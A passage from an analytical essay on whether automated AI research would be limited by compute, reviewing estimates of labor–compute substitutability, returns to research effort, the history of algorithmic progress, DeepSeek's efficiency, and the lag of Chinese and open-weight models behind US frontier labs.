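Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the second column but not for the first, where calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate for 2020 onward is also compatible with 1. The standard errors are too small, because they mostly leave out errors in the underlying data. When they simulated such errors, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Even so, each estimate stays more than two standard errors from 1, on opposite sides.

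### Why one change reverses the result

For a rough calculation with growth rates from other sources, suppose that wages are constant and that each year a dollar buys 49% more computing, frontier training compute grows fivefold and staff grows 2.3-fold. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so it would also grow fivefold.

In the baseline version, each year compute becomes 1.49 times cheaper relative to labor and compute per employee rises 2.2-fold. Because compute per employee changes by a larger factor than the relative price, σ is above 1. Its value is the logarithm of 2.2 divided by the logarithm of 1.49, or about 1.9.

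In the other version, a test at 1% of frontier scale needs five times as much compute each year, so its cost rises 3.4-fold even though chips are getting cheaper. The number of tests a company can run stays constant while its staff grows, so tests per employee fall 2.3-fold. This is a smaller change than the change in price, which gives a σ of about 0.7. The same purchases that looked like companies readily switching to a cheaper input in the first version now look like reluctance to give up one that is getting more expensive.

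The calculation gives 0.7 rather than zero because it requires the coefficients on ln(w/p) and ln(T) in the second equation to add up to 1, as the model implies. Whitfill and Wu estimate the two coefficients separately and take σ from the first. Because they set research compute at a third of training compute, T appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out. Their estimate of σ therefore depends on whether headcount moved with relative prices when training compute is held constant. The 27 observations provide little evidence on this because nearly all the variables rose together.

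The result also depends on the assumed ratio. The same calculation gives a σ of about 0.9 if research compute grew 3.7-fold a year, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, and about 0.5 if it grew sixfold, like Anthropic's total compute. So if experiments have to grow with the frontier, the trends suggest that labor and compute are complements, but probably not the near-perfect complements of the published estimate.

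### Objections and replies

In a post about the work, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to. They argued that if the baseline were right, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the answer, but the answer changes completely. They conceded that this logic is "far from airtight", because an extra variable can make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong.

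The baseline estimate has another problem if better algorithms make experiments cheaper. In that case, the effective price of an experiment fell much faster than the price of chips, and the companies' shift toward compute was a weaker response to falling prices than it seemed. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this would make their baseline estimate wrong. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the rate they suggested, the rough calculation above gives a σ of about 1.3 instead of 1.9. The near-frontier estimate doesn't change, because efficiency cancels out.

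One commenter checked the compute data against OpenAI's accounts. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant error drops out of the regression, and that only an error that varies with relative prices would distort the estimate of σ. They still thought the discrepancy should make people less confident in their results.

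The error probably changed over time. Whitfill and Wu measure training compute from released models but take the one-third ratio from OpenAI's much broader category of training. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, everything other than final runs took about nine times as much R&D compute as the final runs did in 2024. Nobody knows this ratio for 2016, and there is little reason to think it was the same when OpenAI was a small nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot.

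Another critic doubted that the companies minimize costs. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, yet the company spent far more on chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, its ratio of salaries to chip spending was off by a factor of nine from the cost-minimizing ratio. Whitfill and Wu answered that OpenAI's salaries came to 70% of its research compute spending in 2024, not the 28% he had assumed, which cuts the mismatch to less than a factor of four. They accepted the general point, since hiring very quickly is expensive, large buyers of chips may get discounts, and both effects may have changed as the companies grew. A company that wants twice the staff but can't find or absorb them will buy chips instead, and the regression's estimate of how far labor can replace compute will then reflect the hiring problem.

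The estimate also treats all labor as the same. Part of the rise in pay over the ten years went to hiring better researchers, so the price of a given amount of talent rose less than wages did. If speed or skill can replace experiments when headcount can't, a σ estimated from headcount doesn't apply to faster or smarter AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu agreed that their model leaves this out.

Even perfect data from this period would describe companies whose compute per employee was rising, whereas automation would give them far more labor per chip. σ could be different under those conditions, and one author wrote that it may well change over time. If σ fell from above 1 to below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

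There is still no better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, list only the 2025 study in their September 2026 review of the evidence and call its findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Ho and Whitfill estimated r, the returns to research effort, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by comparing the past growth of software efficiency with that of research effort. They used the number of papers in each field as a proxy for research effort and took efficiency growth from earlier studies. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but the intervals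 for the other two fields (0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71) include values well below 1.

Counting papers leaves out compute, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's compute spending and staff, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of spending. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r would be about 0.96, but it would be about 2 with Epoch AI's newer guess of tenfold.

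Chan and colleagues calculate that at the average of the three paper-based estimates, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. Each doubling of efficiency would take 24% less time than the last. But with compute fixed, and a Cobb-Douglas production function that puts two-thirds of the weight on compute, the same parameters make each doubling take 46% longer than the last. That weight comes from spending shares, so the doubts about cost minimization apply here as well.

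The data on both sides of the ratio are poor. Papers on language models don't include the computer vision work that produced residual connections, which nearly all language models now use. OpenAI's inputs leave out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs grew more slowly, which would make the true r higher. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, because some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on the growth of compute in the same years. The output data give only a single average growth rate for each field, which hides any speeding up or slowing down.

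The averages that Chan and colleagues use include a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double research output. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio r is more reliable than the parameters used to calculate it. The estimates are best read as showing that r could easily be above or below 1.

### What a trial would have to measure

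Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of the same data would add little, and proposed randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Whitfill and Wu also planned randomized trials in 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a trial, and a year later Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the data they wanted.

Such a trial should vary labor as well as compute, because σ affects how much the gain from one input depends on the other. It could compare four groups of research projects: one with basic budgets, one with 16 times the labor, one with 16 times the compute, and one with 16 times both. If research follows Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, increasing either input alone speeds up progress fourfold, and increasing both speeds it up sixteenfold. If σ is 0.71, increasing both still speeds up progress sixteenfold, but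 increasing either one alone speeds it up only 2.8-fold.

Budgets have to differ by a large factor to tell the two cases apart. Doubling one input alone multiplies a project's result by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.38 at σ = 0.71. If luck typically moves a result up or down by a factor of two, distinguishing the cases by the usual statistical standards would take almost 7,000 projects per group with doublings, compared with about 30 with sixteenfold increases.

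This is a problem for the cheapest alternative that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No manager can tell a 1.38-fold increase in progress from a 1.41-fold increase. The survey could still test Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier result, since at σ = 0.1 doubling the researchers would speed up progress by only 8%.

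Human labor makes a large trial expensive. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun and estimates that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* already tracks how much compute an AI agent uses, but it gives every model the same 40 GPU-hours. If a basic attempt costs about $100 in chip time and $100 in inference, running 30 projects in each of the four groups would cost roughly $200,000.

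METR finds that agents tend to beat people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones, apparently because they run out of the kinds of improvement they can find. Researchers running a trial with agents could mistake this for a shortage of compute. The group with 16 times as much of both inputs guards against this, because agents that have run out of ideas will do badly even with the extra compute. Using several models of different ability would also show whether better labor replaces experiments more easily than additional labor does.

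The trial would need a task that the agents' developer hasn't trained them on, with a clear score, steady past progress and results that are easy to check. METR thinks the speedrun meets most of these conditions. *TasteVal* allows 120 hours on a single chip, so a project with 640 GPU-hours would need several chips or a later deadline. A short trial would also probably make replacing compute with labor look harder than it is, since researchers need time to learn how to work with few experiments.

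None of this would settle whether experiments have to grow with the frontier, the question that separates Whitfill and Wu's two results. To settle it, the trial would have to score each discovery at a much larger scale than the researchers worked at, and repeat this with gaps of, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 times. If groups with little compute fall further behind as the gap widens, the near-frontier version is closer to the truth. Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few companies could run such a test at frontier scale. Scoring just 20 discoveries, each with 1% of GPT-4.5's training compute, would cost about $70 million.

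## The historical record of algorithmic progress and growing compute

Over the past decade, algorithms improved enormously, and the compute for experiments and training grew even faster. Nobody has run a controlled trial to test whether the improvements needed that growth, so this record is only observational evidence. If they did need it, algorithmic progress would slow down on fixed hardware, however many automated researchers a laboratory had.

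Algorithmic progress can depend on growing compute in two ways. Researchers may need more compute to find an algorithm, because only large experiments reveal that it works. Or an algorithm may save a larger share of the compute in big training runs than in small ones. A small experiment can reveal an algorithm of this second kind, whose benefits then keep growing for years. Only the first kind of dependence makes experiment compute a bottleneck on discovery, but the second can inflate measured progress, because old algorithms save more in larger runs.

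The disputed figure comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study of older language models, led by Anson Ho. The study estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, assuming that efficiency rises steadily. Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't observed a gain that large in their data, and that recent innovations might do little for small models.

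### Gains that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by retraining old and new designs. They began with *ablations*, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. Their test model was a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its modern parts with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

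Individual changes saved little compute. The largest saving was 1.87-fold, from moving a step that keeps the model's internal numbers stable. A better method for updating the parameters saved 1.67-fold, and a better way of encoding word order saved 1.44-fold. The changes also saved less together than their separate gains suggest. Reverting four of them at once should have raised the compute needed 3.55-fold but raised it only 1.33-fold. Compared with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, all the changes together saved 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the experiments didn't cover brings the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

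Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 20 and 29 million parameters. In both designs, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of training compute C:

avoidable error = k × C^(−a)

The exponent a is 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with the older parts, and 0.067 for an LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, which means it more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives 77-fold.

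The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers split extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of it on larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, and by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

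At that level, the estimated total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The first two depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even without new inventions.

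The estimate of 3,360 is fragile because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% gives estimates from 485 to 35,860. In Epoch AI's article on software progress, Ho objects that the way gains depend on scale may itself change as scale grows. He also notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily. Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains at larger scales, but that claim is too strong because the result comes from models with under 30 million parameters.

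Another experiment found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer designs reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold and newer text reduced it 12-fold. Using both reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison using earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues.

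| Estimate | Period | Compute per training run | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2014–2023 | growing with the frontier | 22,000× | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | growing to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | fixed at 10^16 FLOP | about 20× | 1.3× |
| Forethought | 2017–2025 | fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 1.9× |
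| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | fixed at 10^19 FLOP | about 15× | 1.6× |

### Changes that make small models worse

Some changes even harm small models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call an advance compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale. They trained two small versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each and measured how much compute each change saved. A figure below 1 means the change wasted compute.

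| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, much like the new attention layer in the opening example. A researcher who tested it only on the smaller model would have dropped it.

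But two model sizes so close together can't establish a trend. The three supposedly compute-independent changes also lost almost half their combined benefit in the larger model. The last two results in the right-hand column are inconsistent with the paper's definition, because both kinds of attention ended with a lower error than the unmodified model and so should have figures above 1. If the correct figures are above 1, the dependence on scale is stronger than Sanderson and colleagues reported.

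Josephson (2025), a member of the team, went further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, writing that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain and that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The 99% figure makes the imbalance look larger than it is. The team's estimates from the literature are 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention and 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, compared with about 1.7-fold each for layer normalization and rotary encoding. On a logarithmic scale, the first three make up 86% to 89% of the total, almost the same as Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. The two results agree partly because the transformer dominates both calculations.

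Josephson's claim about development doesn't fit the transformer. The team's lower estimate for the transformer comes from the original 2017 paper, in which a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well at translation as a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19. A current chip could do the transformer's training run in about three hours. The transformer's advantage kept growing with scale, but it was already obvious in a run this small.

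### How much compute the discoveries took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured the compute it took to discover 36 pretraining innovations that were used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

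Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training. Most of these were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which engineers can check without training a whole model, though the check may need many chips. The compute used for the rest grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute used for frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year. As a share of a frontier run, the compute used for a typical innovation therefore fell by almost 40% a year. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only near-frontier experiments produce useful discoveries.

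Barnett also asked which innovations could have been developed under a limit on compute. Capping each project at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. The transformer could have been developed under either cap. All the experiments in its paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips of the time. That much compute would cost about $80 today at $2 per GPU-hour.

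The newer innovations would have fared much worse. Seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop, over a thousand times as much as the transformer. DeepSeek-V3 used three of the company's innovations, a mixture-of-experts design, a memory-saving attention layer and a method of predicting several words at once. The experiments on each one, totalled over many runs, used around 5% as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 later did. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 10^24 FLOP to develop, or roughly $2 million of compute.

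These figures leave out unpublished failed experiments, most of the later testing at larger scale, and everything that closed laboratories keep secret, so they understate the compute that went into discovery. But they measure the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute, and under a cap they could have run smaller tests or stopped them sooner. Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer alone probably contributed more than all the others combined.

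### Mixture-of-experts, from idea to frontier

Mixture-of-experts is an example of an idea that took little compute to test but decades to reach frontier models. In an ordinary transformer, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

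The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, as Sanderson and colleagues recount. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues showed that it helped language models of modest size. For larger versions, developers had to keep the router from overusing a few experts and spread the experts over many chips without losing too much time to communication. By 2022, researchers at Google had built the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times faster than an ordinary model using the same amount of arithmetic per token.

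In January 2024, DeepSeek adopted the mixture-of-experts design with more and smaller experts. Its 16-billion-parameter model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B using 40% of the compute. By Barnett's count, the experiments used 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $240,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. In August, DeepSeek introduced a better way to balance the load among the experts, which took about $5,500 of compute to develop. In December, it released DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours.

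Estimates of the compute saving vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites one paper that found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. Both papers found that the saving grows with compute. If they are right, more than 88% of past gains depended on scale.

The basic idea predated DeepSeek-V3 by 33 years, and small tests were enough to show its promise. Most of the remaining work was engineering for large clusters, which takes both engineers and clusters to test on. More of either might have brought the design to the frontier sooner, but its history doesn't show which was scarcer.

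### Inputs that grew together

It is hard to tell from the historical record what caused algorithmic progress, because nearly everything that could have caused it grew at once. Growing budgets paid for increases in training compute, which rose about 4.1-fold a year, and in research compute and staff, which grew 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold at OpenAI according to Ho and Whitfill's figures.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year and depended on only one input, raised to some power. An exponent of 1.24 on staff, 0.79 on research compute, or 0.73 on the compute used in training runs would reproduce the trend exactly. When every input grows at a steady rate, the trend can't show which explanation is right. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no chips, its progress would speed up enormously under the first explanation and not at all under the other two.

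Cause and effect can also run the other way, since laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out what this does to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. In simplified form, the method fits this equation:

ln(error) = constant − β × ln(data) − b × year

The rate of algorithmic progress is b/β, so underestimating β makes the rate too high. This could happen because a laboratory with excellent algorithms might collect less data, being already ahead, and the statistics would then underestimate the effect of data. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found 0.04, so the true rate might be nine times lower, which would reduce progress from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year.

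Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low value to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also go the other way if the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

Retraining old models avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter decides how much compute each one gets. Such experiments can measure how an algorithm's benefit changes with scale, but not how long researchers would have taken to invent it without growing compute.

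### Two readings of the record

For a skeptic of fast progress on fixed hardware, the two kinds of dependence reinforce each other. An algorithm that helps only at scale looks unimpressive in small tests, so a shortage of compute makes the best ideas harder to find as well as less valuable. Small experiments can even mislead a whole field. Kaplan and colleagues got their scaling rule wrong partly because their models were too small, and the study that corrected it took 10^23 FLOP. In an extreme version of this view, which Cunningham and colleagues set out as a model, better algorithms stop adding capability beyond a limit set by the available training compute. Automated researchers could then invent many better algorithms that would have no effect until larger data centers were ready.

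Slower progress at fixed compute would also lower the returns to research effort, r. The estimate of 0.96 from OpenAI's inputs assumed that efficiency triples every year. With Patel and Han's figure of 1.6-fold a year, r would be about 0.4, far too low for an explosion.

Those who expect fast progress can answer that if a laboratory stopped adding chips today, it would still train at today's frontier scale and would immediately get the full benefit of a new scale-dependent algorithm. It would lose only the automatic growth in the benefit from old algorithms. The low rates in the table come from scales that leading developers had long since moved beyond, so they probably understate what researchers could achieve by concentrating on one scale. Forethought adds that each new scale may make possible algorithms that nobody has looked for yet, which makes past rates a poor guide, since they could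 be too high or too low.

Finding such algorithms may not take huge experiments either. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments, including those that showed the transformer's steeper curve, took three days on eight old V100 chips, though the researchers knew in advance which design would perform better. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's observation that much of the progress in training data looks like the kind automated researchers could make by simply trying different data.

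The second reading is more convincing about the gains from new ideas, because a laboratory with fixed hardware keeps the scale it has already reached. The evidence on discovering those ideas is less clear. The transformer took little compute to discover, but it is nearly a decade old, and DeepSeek used thousands of times more compute on each of its main ideas in 2024. DeepSeek's compute use would be strong evidence of a bottleneck if researchers with far fewer chips had been unable to find or validate the same ideas.

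## Comparisons of research groups with much and little compute

If a shortage of experiments holds research back, a group with few chips should make fewer discoveries per researcher than an equally able group with many. Chinese AI companies and universities have worked for years with far less compute than the leading American companies, so they offer a natural comparison. They also tend to have more labor per chip, and automation would move a laboratory in that direction. The statistical estimates, by contrast, are based on companies, including DeepSeek, whose labor per chip was falling.

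The CES formula shows how large a difference to expect. Suppose two groups have equally good staffs of the same size, compute and labor have equal weight (α = 0.5), and the richer group has the two in balance. The poorer group's research is then slower by these factors:

| Compute gap | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
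| 40 times | 6.3 | 8.8 | 12 |

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and guesses that this makes its research about 1.9 times faster. OpenAI's projected R&D compute for 2025 was about 40 times what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. The columns hardly differ at a tenfold gap, so a comparison of this kind can show whether compute matters but not how well labor substitutes for it.

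### Inventing, copying and distilling

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of their competitors' compute can make up for the shortage by using what they have more efficiently. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method that doubles every developer's efficiency leaves such a gap unchanged, so a method can close it only by helping developers with little compute much more than those with a lot.

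A poorly funded developer could in principle take the lead by inventing better algorithms. Scarcity pushes it to look for savings, and trying a risky idea uses less compute in a smaller training run. But it can run fewer experiments, has trouble hiring, and gains less than its rivals from algorithms whose benefits grow with scale. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, and expects well-funded developers to innovate faster, if anything.

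The success of research groups with more compute is weaker evidence for the importance of compute than it appears. The transformer's experiments would cost about $80 today, so Google's advantage in developing it was probably its researchers. Epoch AI concedes that such ideas may not have needed much compute.

Copying a result is faster than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and before the full method was public. The team's program scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, against 90% for the original, and used roughly half the training compute. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. But rich developers copy too, especially from competitors who publish their models, and a copier still has to train a new model while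 the leader keeps advancing.

Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. A follower that knows what works should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up more of its R&D compute. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share hardly fits it. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's, although that figure is a lower bound. Even with the video models, MiniMax's share is under a quarter, so knowing that an idea works evidently doesn't save a company most of the work of implementing it.

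*Distillation*, as the industry loosely uses the term, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It passes Epoch AI's test best because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, the distilled models matched other models' scores on hard science questions with several times less pretraining compute, and on a mathematics test with orders of magnitude less. Savings across a broad range of abilities are smaller, and Epoch AI tentatively guesses that they are several-fold but less than tenfold.

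Distillation doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of gathering millions of exchanges with Claude, which may amount to 100 billion tokens. But the student model can't be much smaller than its teacher without performing worse. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. Leading groups can also limit distillation by not releasing their best models.

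Epoch AI concludes that developers probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though it calls its evidence limited. It also finds that the most effective way to catch up is distillation, which transfers abilities that another model already has. This finding matters more for the question of experiments, because a company can distill a model without discovering anything. A good distilled model is therefore no evidence that its makers can do research on few chips.

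### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best case for the view that clever researchers can do without much compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 57 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, gives DeepSeek-V3 a composite benchmark score of 94.1, just below the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out seven months earlier.

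The $5.6 million is the cost of one training run. DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. *How DeepSeek Did It* also lists salaries, data and failed runs as missing costs. DeepSeek had also tested two of V3's main components in its previous large model, DeepSeek-V2, so training V2 served as a large experiment for V3.

If DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai, the total would be $25 million to $58 million. This is probably too low, because DeepSeek was also working on other models. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, SemiAnalysis also counts the $5.6 million as a small part of the total cost. Even several times $58 million would be far below the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024.

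DeepSeek made discoveries of its own on this budget, including *multi-head latent attention* (MLA). While a model generates text, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. MLA stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. DeepSeek's models need 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of Llama's 52, so the same chips can serve more users or run more automated AI researchers.

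Another is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method of reinforcement learning. The usual method trains a second model to predict the first model's score, and rewards the first model for beating the prediction. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so the model learns to favor the right ones. GRPO needs fewer chips because it doesn't use a second model to predict scores.

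The published experiments on MLA used around 5% as much compute as V3's final run, or about $280,000 worth. They were near-frontier in scale relative to DeepSeek's own models, but cost less than 0.1% as much as the GPT-4.5 run. So a company can make a valuable discovery with much smaller experiments than those the richest laboratories run, though it is unknown how many failed ideas DeepSeek also paid to test.

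DeepSeek's staff may also be unusually good. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had implemented many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks well.

### A steady lag behind a large compute gap

The United States had roughly ten times China's compute in May 2025, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Parrack's figure for October 2026 is nine times, and Dan Wang's is seven, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* a few weeks later. The gap in chip production is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centers, built by Huawei in Inner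 Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Chinese developers have had more compute than Huawei's production suggests because, as Epoch AI notes, the leading ones have never relied mainly on domestic chips.

Several groups have measured how far behind the resulting models are. Most look at *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and which now come largely from Chinese companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses tests of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

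| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, time horizon | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
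| Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | 64 days | Raschka |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models score well on well-known tests partly because they were trained for them. Raschka also warns that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer than the shortest estimates.

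Even so, the lag is short. Suppose a Chinese company had a tenth of an American rival's compute and learned nothing from outside. In the Cobb-Douglas case, it would progress at about a third of the American pace and fall eight months further behind each year, so after three years it would be two years behind. Instead, Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. Either compute hardly affects the pace of research, or Chinese companies owe much of their progress to American ones.

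The second explanation is more likely. A company that reproduces whatever the leaders did seven months ago moves at the leaders' pace, however productive its own researchers are. In Barry's comparison, the best open model on hacking tests is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, which had about a fortieth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. At a sixth or less of the leader's pace, Z.ai's own research could not by itself have kept the company within seven months of the leader.

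Diminishing returns also make model capability an imprecise measure of research progress. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) modeled a developer that always spends $1,000 on training and a rival whose budget grows exponentially. The rival pulls ahead at first, but each extra dollar reduces prediction error by less, so the gap in error eventually shrinks. Two companies can therefore have similarly capable models even if one has made many more discoveries.

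A better test may be coming. In November 2026, the US government and American laboratories moved to stop Chinese companies from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, and distilling American models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). But if the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much came from losing chips and how much from losing access to better models.

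### Universities

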